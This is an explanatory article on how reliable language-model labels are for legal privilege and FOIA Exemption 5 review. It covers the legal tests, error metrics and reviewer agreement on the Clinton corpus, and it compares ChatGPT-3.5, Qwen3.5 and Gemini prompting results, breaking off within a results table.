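# Reliability of Language-Model Labels in Legal Document Review, from Privilege Review to Government Records

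## The legal categories and how labelling errors are counted

Document review means sorting documents by legal category before an outsider sees them. Companies do it in litigation when an opponent demands documents, and government agencies do it when a member of the public requests records. People did all of this by reading until software began to help, and some lawyers now use large language models for part of it. These are AI systems that can read a document and apply written instructions to it. The reliability of their labels depends partly on the models and partly on the law, because several legal categories depend on facts that are not in the document.

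In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) describe the Clinton corpus, a public set of Clinton White House records that they annotated for one kind of privilege. One example they reproduce is an email about needle exchange that Sandra Thurman, a White House official working on AIDS policy, sent to a colleague on 12 January 1998. Thurman wrote that her side had commented on some proposed wording and that she would forward the memo. She said the health department planned to do nothing until a nominee named Satcher had been confirmed, and that AIDS groups still opposed any law-enforcement element in a compromise, as did she and General McCaffrey. She ended by saying that she would meet the national AIDS groups again that week. Baron, Sayed and Oard marked the first three paragraphs as exempt from release and the sentence about the meeting as not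 exempt.

Suppose a requester had asked for these records in 1998. Releasing the third paragraph would have revealed which officials opposed which compromise while the argument was still going on, and no later correction could have undone that. If a reviewer had blacked out the last paragraph, the requester would have missed a harmless sentence that the public had a right to read, and could not have known it was harmless.

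### Responsiveness and the privileges

Reviewers usually start by deciding whether a document is responsive, meaning that it falls within what the opponent or requester asked for. In litigation, the opponent normally sets the criteria in written requests for production. Responsiveness review was the first part of the work to use software, under the name technology-assisted review (TAR). *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) describes the machine-learning form of TAR, in which a person codes a small subset of the documents as responsive or not, and the software infers from those examples how to label or rank the rest. In the variant that Grossman and Cormack developed, the software keeps presenting the documents it rates most likely to be responsive and learns from each new decision, until it finds hardly any more responsive documents.

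A party can withhold a responsive document if it is privileged. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting or giving legal advice. A company lawyer who comments on the price of a deal may be giving business advice, which the privilege does not cover. A client who copies an unconnected outsider on a genuine legal question may destroy its confidentiality. A footer reading "privileged and confidential" does not settle whether a document is privileged.

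Attorney work product is material that lawyers, or people working under them, prepare in anticipation of litigation, even if no lawsuit has started. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), most courts ask whether the document exists at least partly because of the prospect of litigation. An ordinary business report does not qualify, even if someone later puts it in a litigation file. The reviewer therefore has to know why the document was written, which the text may not reveal.

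The deliberative process privilege belongs to the government. It covers internal communications that are both predecisional and deliberative, roughly the advice and argument that come before a decision. Agencies invoke it mostly under Exemption 5 of FOIA, which covers internal memorandums and letters that a litigant could not routinely obtain from the agency. Exemption 5 also includes attorney-client privilege and work product.

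In litigation, an opponent can sometimes overcome work-product or deliberative process protection by showing a strong enough need for the document. Under FOIA, the Department of Justice explains, courts do not weigh the requester's need. A label assigned for one purpose may therefore be wrong for the other.

### Exemption 5, test by test

The reviewer first asks whether the record is internal to the executive branch. Baron and colleagues ask whether the author and all the recipients work there. The reviewer can often tell from the address lines, and a newspaper article attached to an email clearly does not qualify. The hard cases involve outsiders who advise the government. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused the exemption for communications between the Interior Department and several Indian tribes, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests and seeking a government benefit at the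 expense of other applicants. Ten years later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed it for advice that the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors had requested from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A reviewer cannot tell from a letter's wording whether its writer was a disinterested adviser or an applicant.

The record must also be predecisional, meaning it was written before the agency adopted the policy in question. A date helps only if the reviewer also knows when the agency made the decision, or what process the document fed into. The Supreme Court has held that an agency need not point to one specific decision, but *Deliberative Process Privilege*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which represents the requesters' side, lists appeals courts that have required one. Courts also consider who wrote to whom. Advice to a superior is more likely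 to be predecisional than a memo to a subordinate, which may simply be an instruction, though courts look beyond job titles to who actually makes the decision.

A document can also lose this status after it is written. In 2005 an appeals court in New York ordered the release of a Justice Department memorandum on immigration enforcement because the department had repeatedly relied on it in public as the legal basis for its policy. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit protected a legal opinion written for the FBI because the FBI had never publicly adopted its reasoning. Neither a reviewer nor a model could have predicted these rulings from the text of the documents alone.

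The third test is whether the material is deliberative, meaning that it recommends, weighs or gives an opinion as part of the give-and-take before a decision. A careful reader can come closer to applying this test from the page alone than either of the others. "We should drop the law-enforcement element," for example, is deliberative on almost any reading. But the law still has gaps, and courts have split over talking points, the notes that staff prepare for an official's public appearance. Two rulings from the same federal trial court in 2018 pointed opposite ways. Talking points also caused much of the disagreement between the two lawyers who annotated part of the Clinton corpus.

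Then the reviewer has to separate fact from opinion. Purely factual material is generally not protected, and the U.S. Code requires agencies to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record once they have deleted the exempt parts. Labels therefore apply most naturally to passages. Baron and colleagues report that reviewers often default to whole documents in a first review because they lack time, and leave the paragraph-by-paragraph work for an appeal.

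Facts can be deliberative too, if choosing them required judgement. The standard illustration is a report for the US Attorney General on whether to let Kurt Waldheim, a former UN Secretary-General, enter the country. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit protected most of the report's factual material, because staff had picked it out of a vast number of documents to help an official decide. It refused to protect a chronology of Waldheim's military career, which was a comprehensive collection of the essential facts and reflected no point of view. Another appeals court later declined to follow the reasoning about selected facts. Applying that reasoning requires a reviewer to have some idea of what the author left out. Even without that complication, statements can be hard to classify. In Thurman's email, the annotators marked her remark about having commented on the wording as exempt and her remark about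 the coming meeting as not exempt, although both read like reports of fact.

Even when information meets all these tests, since 2016 an agency may withhold it only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard* describes how the D.C. Circuit applied this requirement in 2021, in a case the group had brought against the FBI. The agency must explain concretely how release "would", not "could", impair its deliberations, and a stock sentence about candour is not enough. The requirement also applies to the other privileges. In another 2021 case, a trial court ordered the border agency to release some attorney-client records because the agency had argued only that disclosure would undermine the privilege.

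Foreseeable harm depends on current events, agency policy and what is already public, so it is the test that can least be judged from the text alone. Baron and colleagues told their annotators to ignore it, so an "exempt" label in the Clinton corpus means only that a paragraph falls within the scope of the privilege, not that an agency could lawfully withhold it.

Finally, the deliberative process privilege does not apply to records created 25 years or more before the request. Checking this requires only comparing the record's date with the request's date, but the latter is not on the record. Thurman's email was a presidential record, so it came under different rules, and it is now public. If it had been an ordinary agency record, the privilege would not have applied to any request made on or after 12 January 2023. The limit does not apply to attorney-client privilege or work product, so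 a lawyer's memo in the same folder might still be withheld.

### What each error costs

When a reviewer misses a privileged document in litigation, the opponent may read a client's frank account of the facts or a lawyer's view of where the case is weak. Courts have rules for taking back documents produced by mistake, but they cannot make the opponent forget what it read. Under FOIA, a release to one requester is in practice a release to everyone. Over time, such releases also affect officials who do not appear in the documents, because officials who expect to see their advice in the newspaper will write less of it down or make it blander, and decisions may get worse.

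The harm from a wrongly flagged document is harder to notice. An opponent goes to trial without evidence that the rules entitle them to, or the public never learns why an agency acted as it did. A FOIA requester can appeal and then sue, but they have to challenge a passage they cannot read, and a release that arrives after the trial or the election may be of little use. Congress wrote the foreseeable-harm rule in response to this problem, and a House report from that time described the deliberative process privilege as the most used privilege and the one that raised the most concern about overuse.

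FOIA reviewers lean heavily towards flagging. Baron and colleagues describe them as far more worried about missing exempt material than about the volume they must read, and see this as one cause of delay in a system that receives around 800,000 requests a year. The habit is defensible when a second person checks each flag before the agency withholds anything, because a false flag then only adds some reading time, but without that check each false flag becomes a wrongful withholding. There is probably no fixed ratio for weighing false flags against missed exempt material, so anyone choosing a target for a model needs to know what happens to a document after the model labels it.

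### Counting the errors

The usual measures are all calculated from one table of counts. For example, suppose expert reviewers labelled 200 documents in a collection of 10,000 as privileged, and a model flagged 400. The reviewers' labels, called reference labels, serve as the answer key.

| | Privileged | Not privileged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 160 (true positives, TP) | 240 (false positives, FP) | 400 |
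| Model passes it | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 9,560 (true negatives, TN) | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

- Prevalence, the share of the collection that belongs to the category: (TP + FN) / all documents = 200 / 10,000 = 2%
- Recall, the share of privileged documents that the model finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 160 / 200 = 80%
- Precision, the share of flagged documents that really are privileged: TP / (TP + FP) = 160 / 400 = 40%
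- Elusion rate, the share of passed documents that are in fact privileged: FN / (FN + TN) = 40 / 9,600 = about 0.4%

Accuracy, the share of all documents labelled correctly, is close to useless here because so few documents are privileged. The model in the table labels 9,720 documents correctly, or 97.2%. A model that flags nothing labels 9,800 correctly, or 98%, while missing every privileged document.

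The elusion rate has a similar weakness. Reviewers like it because it is easy to estimate. *Evaluate Classifier*, a documentation page from the review-software company Reveal, explains that in an elusion test people read a sample of the documents the model did not flag and count the ones it should have flagged. But the model that flags nothing has an elusion rate equal to the prevalence, which is only 2% here, so a low elusion rate can look excellent even when the model has found nothing.

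Precision and recall pull against each other. Many systems give each document a score and flag everything above a cutoff. A lower cutoff generally raises recall and lowers precision, and a higher one does the reverse. To compare systems with a single number, researchers combine the two in an F-score, where P is precision, R is recall and β sets how much more recall counts:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

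With β = 1 this is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With β = 2 it is F2, which favours recall. Written in counts, the weighting is easier to see:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + FP + 4FN)

F1 weights a miss and a false flag equally, while F2 weights a miss four times as heavily as a false flag. The model in the table scores 0.53 on F1 and 0.67 on F2. A more cautious model that flags 100 documents, 80 of them correctly, has precision of 80% and recall of 40%. Its F1 is also 0.53, but its F2 is only 0.44. Choosing between the two scores means deciding whose loss matters more, even when the choice looks like a technical default.

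F-scores also depend on prevalence, so a score from one collection means little in another. Baron and colleagues chose most of the documents in the Clinton corpus because they were likely to contain deliberative material. In one batch, the lead reviewer marked 166 of 447 paragraphs (37%) as exempt. Flagging every paragraph in that batch would give an F1 of 0.54, slightly higher than the model in the table had at 2% prevalence. Flagging everything in the 10,000-document collection would give an F1 of 0.04.

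The meaning of a recall figure also depends on which documents it is a share of. Lawyers often cut a collection down with search terms before anyone reviews it, and the recall of the later review does not count the responsive documents lost at that stage. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) calculate that if the search terms catch 70% of the responsive documents and the reviewers recognise 70% of those, the whole process has found 49%. They also recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents for each of 51 requests. On average they had 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of what they read was relevant, but they could not tell from that how much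 they had missed.

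## Defining the label and building reference labels

Recall, precision and the other measures treat the reference labels as correct. Before reviewers can make those labels, someone has to turn the legal test into a question they can answer by assigning a fixed code to a fixed piece of text. Baron and colleagues did this for the deliberative process privilege when they built the Clinton corpus. They simplified the law in several places to make the task workable, which affects what any score on the corpus means.

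### The Clinton records and their codes

Exempt records are hard to study because the public cannot see them. Baron and colleagues wanted documents that an agency had withheld under Exemption 5 and later released, since the earlier deletions would have shown what the agency considered exempt, but they could not find enough. They then considered senior officials' files at the National Archives, but COVID-19 had closed the collections to the public, so they turned to records that presidential libraries had put online.

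These records, from the Clinton Library's website, suited the purpose because they included candid policy advice that had once been closed under a restriction known as P5. P5 lets a president close confidential advice, whether given to the president or exchanged among advisers, for up to 12 years. After that, the government cannot use Exemption 5 to withhold it. P5 does not match the deliberative process privilege exactly, and Baron and colleagues found passages that fitted the privilege in many records on which nobody had invoked P5. The labels are therefore new judgements by the project's own reviewers and do not record what any agency withheld.

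Baron and colleagues searched for files under the names of two officials on the White House Domestic Policy Council, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice. They picked 32 of Kagan's 2,945 files and 5 of Rice's 1,072, which gave them 509 documents. They divided these into batches, named K for Kagan or R for Rice. Baron, a lawyer with expertise in FOIA, labelled every batch as Reviewer A. Reviewer B, a second FOIA lawyer, labelled only batch K2.

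Every paragraph received one of four codes:

- D1: the paragraph falls within the scope of the privilege.
- D0: the paragraph has substance but falls outside the privilege, because its content is only factual.
- T0: the passage is trivially non-exempt, such as an email header or a signature block.
- E0: the paragraph comes from a document that a person would rule out at a glance, such as a newspaper article. Reviewer A used this code only in a separate batch called E5.

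For scoring, D1 counts as exempt and the other three labels count as not exempt. The distinction between the three kinds of zero still matters, because a test with many date lines and signatures gives credit for marking them not exempt. These passages are also harder for a model than for a person. A person sees a signature at the foot of a letter, while a model that receives one paragraph at a time may see only a name. In *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege*, a 2023 study that reused the corpus, Baron, Rollings and Oard found that ChatGPT-3.5 gave no clear answer on 45% to 66% of the T0 passages, depending on the prompt.

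The codes leave out draft status as well as foreseeable harm. Reviewer A ignored "DRAFT" headings and labelled every document as if it were a draft, including final versions, because the project was not trying to detect drafts. The final text of an official's testimony, which an agency would normally release, could therefore carry a D1 label in the corpus. In all batches except K5 and E5, Reviewer A also skipped plainly non-exempt documents, including final reports, final legal briefs and papers from lobbying groups. A model tested on those batches rarely has to recognise such documents, although a FOIA office would see them all the time.

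### Paragraphs or sentences

Baron and colleagues labelled whole paragraphs, so a single recommendation can make four surrounding sentences of fact exempt. Branting, Brown and colleagues found a different problem with these labels while building the FOIA Assistant, a program that highlights passages an analyst may want to redact (*Decision support for detecting sensitive text in government records*, 2023). They needed labels that software could learn from the text alone. Two paragraphs show why the existing labels did not suit them.

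One paragraph describes an online maths and science quiz that parents could download for their children from the start of the school year. Every sentence in it reads as fact. Reviewer A had coded it D1 because it appeared in a list of options under the words "The president could:", which made each item a proposal. The other paragraph comes from a letter in which NOW Legal Defense, an outside organisation, urged the White House to support a change to welfare law. Its words "we believe it is essential" clearly signal opinion, but Reviewer A had coded it D0 because the letter came from outside the executive branch. Both labels are legally correct, but someone who saw only the paragraphs would probably get both wrong.

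Branting and colleagues therefore asked instead whether a sentence is deliberative when read in isolation, and labelled it "always deliberative" (AD) if so and Non-AD if not. They labelled the D1 paragraphs sentence by sentence. They dropped D0 paragraphs that came from outside documents, such as the letter. They labelled every sentence in the remaining D0 paragraphs Non-AD without examining each one, reasoning that Reviewer A would not have passed a paragraph containing a deliberative sentence. They ignored the T0 passages.

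The sentence labels are a cleaner test of reading. They are also closer to the line-by-line redaction that is the legal ideal, and an analyst can accept or reject a highlighted sentence faster than a highlighted page. But an AD label no longer shows whether an agency may lawfully withhold the text. An agency could lawfully withhold the quiz paragraph, for example, but its sentences are Non-AD. A model that had learned the AD label perfectly would flag the opinion in the NOW letter, and a separate check would be needed to establish who wrote it. Paragraph labels follow the law more closely, provided the person or model doing the labelling can see the rest of the document. Whole-document labels keep all the context and take the least time, but they cannot show which parts an agency must release.

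Labelling single sentences still requires some judgement. An AD example from Branting and colleagues reports that the health department wanted to raise the possibility of Congress clarifying an issue. One of their Non-AD examples reports that the writer's side had told the Medicaid agency how a policy "should be made". Both report a position that one part of government put to another. The second may have been labelled automatically because it came from a D0 paragraph. If so, it illustrates a weakness in the method, because if Reviewer A wrongly passed a paragraph, all its sentences entered the new set as Non-AD. Branting and colleagues report no second labelling that would show how often this happened.

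Anyone reusing the corpus should also check which version they have. Branting and colleagues count 1,291 AD sentences among 3,962 (33%) in the four batches they used, which exclude K5, where only 8% were AD. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026), the most recent study to use these labels, reports the same 1,291 among 4,502 (29%). The 540 extra sentences are all Non-AD and give a model more chances to wrongly flag a sentence, so precision figures from the two papers are not strictly comparable. Paragraph counts for the five main batches also differ, totaling 2,737 in the original paper and 2,213 in the 2023 ChatGPT study. The difference of 524 is almost exactly the size of batch K1, which may have been left out by accident.

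Larooij and Graus also caution that the documents come from only two officials' files and that the researchers who built the dataset labelled it themselves.

### How far two lawyers agreed

Only K2 allows a check on the labels themselves. Reviewers A and B labelled its paragraphs independently, with these results:

| | B: not exempt | B: exempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: not exempt | 212 | 69 | 281 |
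| A: exempt | 6 | 160 | 166 |
| Total | 218 | 229 | 447 |

They agreed on 212 + 160 = 372 paragraphs, or 83.2%. Two people who labelled at random would also agree on some, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. It is 1 when two reviewers agree on everything and 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Reviewer A marked 37.1% of the paragraphs as exempt and Reviewer B marked 51.2%. If each had scattered those labels at random, both would have chosen "exempt" for 0.371 × 0.512 = 19.0% of paragraphs and "not exempt" for 0.629 × 0.488 = 30.7%, so p_e is 0.497. Then:

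κ = (0.832 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) = 0.67

Baron and colleagues call this substantial agreement, the conventional term, but the figure is probably too high. They write that they ignored T0 codes in this comparison, yet 447 is the size of the whole batch, including headers and signatures. The T0 passages seem to have been counted as ordinary non-exempt paragraphs. Elsewhere in the paper, excluding the T0 passages raises the exempt share of K2 from 50.8% to 65.7%, which implies that there were about 100 of them. If all of these are among the 212, the lawyers agreed on roughly 270 of 345 substantive paragraphs, and kappa falls to about 0.57.

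The lawyers then met to settle their differences. Reviewer A changed 58 paragraphs to exempt and 2 to non-exempt, while Reviewer B changed 4 to exempt and 11 to non-exempt. Either route leads to the same total:

166 + 58 − 2 = 222 exempt paragraphs

229 + 4 − 11 = 222 exempt paragraphs

Of those 222, Reviewer A had originally marked 164, or 74%, and Reviewer B had marked 218, or 98%. An agency that had relied on A alone would have missed about a quarter of what the two lawyers together considered exempt. The percentages differ because A gave way on 60 of the 75 disputed paragraphs, which doesn't prove that B knew the law better. The lawyers' changes add up to 75, so they changed no labels on which they had already agreed, and any mistake they shared is still in the consensus labels.

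Only Reviewer A labeled the other batches. If A read them the same way, those labels may also miss many paragraphs that a second lawyer would have argued for. But K2 may be unusual, because so much of the disagreement there was about talking points and similar lists of questions and answers.

The two conflicting 2018 rulings show why capable lawyers could differ over such documents. In a case brought by the American Center for Law and Justice, the court reasoned that an employee who drafts talking points is giving advice and needs to know it will stay privileged whether or not the speaker follows the script. The court added that anyone could compare a released draft with the speech and work out what the official had decided to drop. In a case brought by Judicial Watch, another requester, the court thought this argument would protect too much. It reasoned that officials give hundreds of speeches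 a day, many of them unrecorded, and that protecting the talking points could put important public statements out of FOIA's reach even after the official had made them.

A reviewer has to choose a line of authority before labeling these paragraphs, so closer reading would not have settled their labels. Baron and colleagues note that measured agreement would have been higher if the two lawyers had decided talking points consistently. Telling both lawyers to follow the same ruling could have achieved this, which would have raised kappa without making the law any clearer.

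Disagreement of this size also limits what a model's score can show. A model that reproduced all of Reviewer A's labels on K2 would, when scored against Reviewer B's labels, have a recall of 160 / 229 = 70%, a precision of 160 / 166 = 96% and an F1 of 0.81. Copying B's labels and scoring against A's would swap the two percentages and leave the F1 unchanged. So if a model has an F1 of about 0.81 against one lawyer on this batch, the score alone can't show whether the model makes mistakes or its labels match the other lawyer's reading of the law.

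### Consistency in litigation review

Baron, Rollings and Oard had no studies of human accuracy on Exemption 5 to compare their results with. Litigation has produced more evidence, mostly on responsiveness, and the two FOIA lawyers look fairly consistent by comparison.

The best-known study, *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), repeated part of a real review. When the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, the Justice Department demanded documents, and 225 lawyers spent about four months sorting 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers relabeled a random sample of 5,000 of the documents without knowing the original decisions. The teams agreed with the original review on 75.6% and 72.0% of the documents and with each other on 70.3%.

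Those percentages look good mainly because most documents were not responsive. Kappa between the two teams was only 0.238. Of the 2,067 documents that at least one team called responsive, both teams called only 580 responsive, or 28%. In K2, both reviewers marked 160 of the 235 paragraphs that at least one of them considered exempt, or 68%. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since K2 was a small, hand-picked batch and both of its reviewers were specialists.

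Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the paper's authors, then ruled on the 1,487 documents that divided the teams. He sided with one team on 796 and the other on 691, so neither was reliably better. Roitblat and Kershaw both had businesses in electronic discovery, and the paper went on to argue that software could replace much manual review, an argument that inconsistency among human reviewers supports. The counts are still useful because they don't depend on that argument, and other researchers have found similar levels of disagreement. For example, Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of reviewers on one set of documents and found low agreement and no group whose labels were clearly superior.

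Roitblat and colleagues distinguish two sources of disagreement. Some disagreement is random, as when a tired reviewer misses a line they would normally catch. The rest is systematic and arises because some reviewers read the request more broadly or narrowly than others, or worry more about one kind of mistake. Extra checking can reduce random disagreement, but systematic disagreement, like the dispute over talking points, will remain until someone with authority decides how to read the request.

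Errors in the reference labels can change a system's score considerably. In the 2008 legal track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government-backed series of search evaluations, teams could appeal a volunteer assessor's label to a lawyer acting as the senior litigator. Roitblat and colleagues report that the teams appealed 966 labels and the lawyer reversed about 80% of them. On one topic, the appeals raised the leading team's recall by 47%, to 62%, although its search results had not changed.

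TREC extended this method to privilege in 2010, using emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. Vinjumur (2015) describes the labelling in *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery*. A senior litigator wrote instructions, and assessors applied them to 6,766 document families, each consisting of an email and its attachments. Two assessors labelled 730 of the families and disagreed on 76, or 10%. This is a much lower rate of disagreement than the Verizon teams had, but it doesn't show how many of the agreed families were privileged, and two assessors can easily agree about obviously non-privileged email.

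The litigator ruled on those 76 families, another 237 that the competing teams had appealed, and a random sample of 223. More than half of these 536 families were included because someone had disputed them, so the set did not represent ordinary email. Vinjumur had to resample it to get a fair test set of 252.

Vinjumur, Oard and Paik (2014), in *Assessing the reliability and reusability of an E-discovery privilege test collection*, examined how well the assessors' labels matched the litigator's view. They compared the resulting measurement error with sampling error, which affects whether the collection can be used to evaluate systems fairly if they did not help create it. Measurement error was the larger problem, which is a reason to spend a fixed budget on more checking of labels before paying for more labels.

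### A procedure for reference labels

These studies suggest a way of building a reference set that avoids at least the errors they uncovered.

1. Write the definition before labelling starts. It should fix the unit and the codes, and tell reviewers how much of the document they may look at. It should also list what they are to assume, for example that every document is a draft or that harm does not matter. Examples near the boundary help most, such as factual items in a list of options or a report of someone else's recommendation.

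2. Have two qualified reviewers label the same random sample independently. Remove headers and signatures before measuring agreement, or report them separately. Publish the full table as well as kappa, because the table for K2 shows something that 0.67 does not, namely that nearly all the disagreement ran in one direction.

3. Send every disagreement to an adjudicator who has authority over the matter and does not know which reviewer chose which label. The adjudicator should also see a random sample of the items on which the reviewers agreed, as the TREC litigator did, since shared mistakes will otherwise go unnoticed. Keep the original labels. Without them, nobody could have worked out how far Reviewer A's first reading of K2 was from the consensus.

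4. Give the adjudicator a code for items on which the law is unsettled, with a note of the conflicting authorities. Missing facts need a separate code. When Branting and colleagues asked FOIA experts from a federal agency to sort deliberative statements, one of the piles they offered was for statements that required more information. An email address or a decision date may settle a case of that kind, but it will not settle whether talking points are privileged.

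Scoring then has to account explicitly for the unsettled items. Suppose a test set has 200 clearly exempt paragraphs and 40 unsettled ones, and a model flags 180 of the 200 but none of the 40. Its recall is 90% if the unsettled paragraphs are not exempt and 75% if they are. An agency whose courts have chosen a reading of the exemption can use the matching figure, and everyone else should report both.

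## Choosing a prompt and a model

With a set of reference labels, an office can compare ways of labeling its documents with a model. Researchers have done this on the Clinton corpus with a 2023 model and again in 2026 with two newer ones. In both studies, changing the prompt (the instructions and text given to the model) changed the scores a great deal. Many scores were worse than a reviewer would get by flagging every document.

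### From document to label

A model needs text, so scanned documents must first be converted with optical character recognition (OCR) software. Handwriting is a common problem. *OCR and redaction with Qwen 3.5*, an online guide to doing this work with open models, uses a handwritten note that is hard to decipher as its first example. In government files, a handwritten note in the margin may be the most candid thing on the page, and if the software drops it, the model can't flag it. Reviewers should label documents from the page images, because if they use the same extracted text as the model, the recall figure won't reflect the loss.

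The next step is to split the text into the units that the reviewers labelled, usually paragraphs or sentences. The prompt can still include text around the unit being labelled. The quiz paragraph in the Clinton corpus, for example, is a proposal only because of the words that introduce its list, so the prompt must include those words. It is safest to send the whole document with the target passage marked, but this costs more because the model processes the same pages again for every passage. Simple rules can remove most headers and signature blocks beforehand.

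The prompt should also include metadata, such as the sender, recipients, date and subject, because the internal and predecisional tests depend on it.

The prompt also needs to define the label. The shortest prompts only name the law and rely on what the model learned in training. Baron and colleagues (2023) tried this with a paragraph from a 1997 email that set out one of three options for a bill on Superfund, an environmental programme. ChatGPT-3.5 answered that the paragraph was not exempt because it discussed "potential strategy options", even though that is close to a definition of deliberation. A good definition includes the assumptions the reviewers worked under, for example that every document is a draft, or that talking points follow a particular court ruling. Without these assumptions, a model can apply the law correctly and still choose the wrong label.

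The prompt also has to separate the instructions from the document. When Baron and colleagues submitted the line "Let me know what you think. Thanks Elena.", ChatGPT-3.5 replied that as an AI language model it had no personal opinions.

Many prompts include a few labelled examples, which is called few-shot prompting. A zero-shot prompt has none. The examples must come from outside the test set, and preferably from different documents, or the score will be too high.

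Chain-of-thought prompting requires the model to write its reasoning before giving a label. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends only on the prompt and the text already written, so reasons that follow the label can't influence it. ChatGPT-3.5 often gave its answer first and the supporting case afterwards, so asking for case law may not have made it use any law to reach its answer.

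A fixed output format lets software collect thousands of labels. Baron and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, grouped the answers by their opening words, and then had to classify just over 200 individually. Larooij and Graus required a short structured record ending in 0 or 1. For redaction, the output must also include the exact text to be removed. In the tests for *RedactionBench* (2026), which concern personal information, Claude Opus 4.6 had to copy each such string verbatim, and separate software made the replacements.

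Even a well-formed answer can contradict itself. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied search results that an older version of Google's Gemini Flash graded correctly and a newer version graded wrongly. In 18% of these cases under the more elaborate of their two prompts, the newer version's reasoning was sound but its final score contradicted it. This percentage is rough because Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the versions under study, diagnosed all of these errors, and the researchers checked only 50 of the diagnoses by hand. An office can look for the same fault by reading a sample of its own model's answers.

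The last decision is whether to let the model answer "unsure". If it has to answer yes or no, its labels don't show which passages have too little information to decide. In live work, a person can read the passages marked unsure, but in a test, whoever scores the model has to decide how to count them.

### ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023

Baron and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 the 1,719 paragraphs coded D0 or D1, one at a time, with five prompts. The simplest was "Would the following be protected under FOIA exemption 5?" The others added requests for reasons or case law, and two also included the document's metadata. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but when they repeated the same prompt on one passage, ChatGPT added a paragraph about a law-enforcement exemption that did not apply.

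Many answers were hedged, so one of the researchers sorted all the answers into five groups: definitely exempt, possibly exempt, unsure, possibly non-exempt and definitely non-exempt. Hard scoring accepts only the two "definitely" groups, while soft scoring also accepts the two "possibly" groups. In the main results, any answer outside the accepted groups counts as wrong, whatever the reference label. An unsure answer therefore counts as a miss if the paragraph is exempt and as a false flag if it is not.

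With the simplest prompt, ChatGPT called about 29 paragraphs definitely exempt and was correct on 21 of them, a precision of 71%. Under hard scoring, precision is only 6%, because about 300 hedged answers on non-exempt paragraphs also count as false flags.

Soft scoring gives these results:

| Prompt asks for | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if "unsure" counts as non-exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.474 | 0.352 | 0.404 | 0.438 |
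| Label and reasons | 0.498 | 0.441 | 0.468 | 0.488 |
| Label, reasons and case law | 0.535 | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.531 |
| Label and reasons, with metadata | 0.541 | 0.605 | 0.571 | 0.596 |
| Label, reasons and case law, with metadata | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.584 | 0.610 |
| (Flag every paragraph) | 0.450 | 1.000 | 0.620 | 0.620 |

The best prompt reached an F1 of 0.584, or 0.610 if unsure answers count as non-exempt. Flagging every paragraph would have scored 0.620, but it would not have reduced the amount of reading. ChatGPT did separate exempt from non-exempt paragraphs to some extent. With the best prompt, it flagged about half of all paragraphs and found 65% of the exempt ones, while a random half would have contained about 50%. But a conventional classifier trained on labels from the same corpus had already reached an F1 of 0.704.

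The prompt that did best under soft scoring did worst under hard scoring, with an F1 of 0.015. The request for case law seems to have made ChatGPT's answers less definite. When the researchers provided metadata and asked for reasons, ChatGPT labeled 19% of paragraphs definitely exempt. When they also asked for case law, this fell to 1%. They found no invented cases in the answers, though one answer they reprint attributes an appeals court's ruling to the Supreme Court.

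Adding metadata to the prompt made the largest difference. With the prompt that asked only for reasons, it raised recall from 44% to 61% and precision from 50% to 54%. With the prompt that also asked for case law, it raised recall from 48% to 65%, but precision fell by less than a point. Part of the gain in recall came from flagging more paragraphs of every kind. If unsure answers count as non-exempt, the published figures imply that the share of non-exempt paragraphs wrongly flagged rose from about 30% to 35% with the first prompt and from 27% to 40% with the second. Metadata therefore clearly improved the labels with the first prompt, but much of the extra recall with the second came from this increase in flagging.

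### Qwen3.5 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2026

In May 2026, Larooij and Graus tested two newer models on the corpus's sentence labels, with 1,291 deliberative sentences among 4,502. Qwen3.5 9B is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own machine. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fast, inexpensive model that Google runs in the cloud. The researchers tried eight ways of prompting each:

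- Zero-shot: the model answers whether the sentence would be considered deliberative under Exemption 5, without further guidance.
- Few-shot: the prompt adds five labelled sentences chosen at random from other batches.
- Few-shot, hard examples: the five sentences are ones the model had labelled wrongly in the zero-shot test.
- Chain of thought: the prompt explains "predecisional" and "deliberative", and the model has to consider each before it gives a label.
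- Chain of thought with hard examples: the five examples now include model reasoning.
- Majority vote: a second run of the model sees the first label and gives its own, and a third run breaks any tie.
- Critic and judge: the first run uses chain of thought, a second criticises its reasoning, and a third decides if they disagree.
- Critic and judge with hard examples: the first run also gets five hard examples.

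| | Qwen precision | Qwen recall | Qwen F2 | Gemini precision | Gemini recall | Gemini F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.708 | 0.458 | 0.493 | 0.554 | 0.808 | 0.740 |
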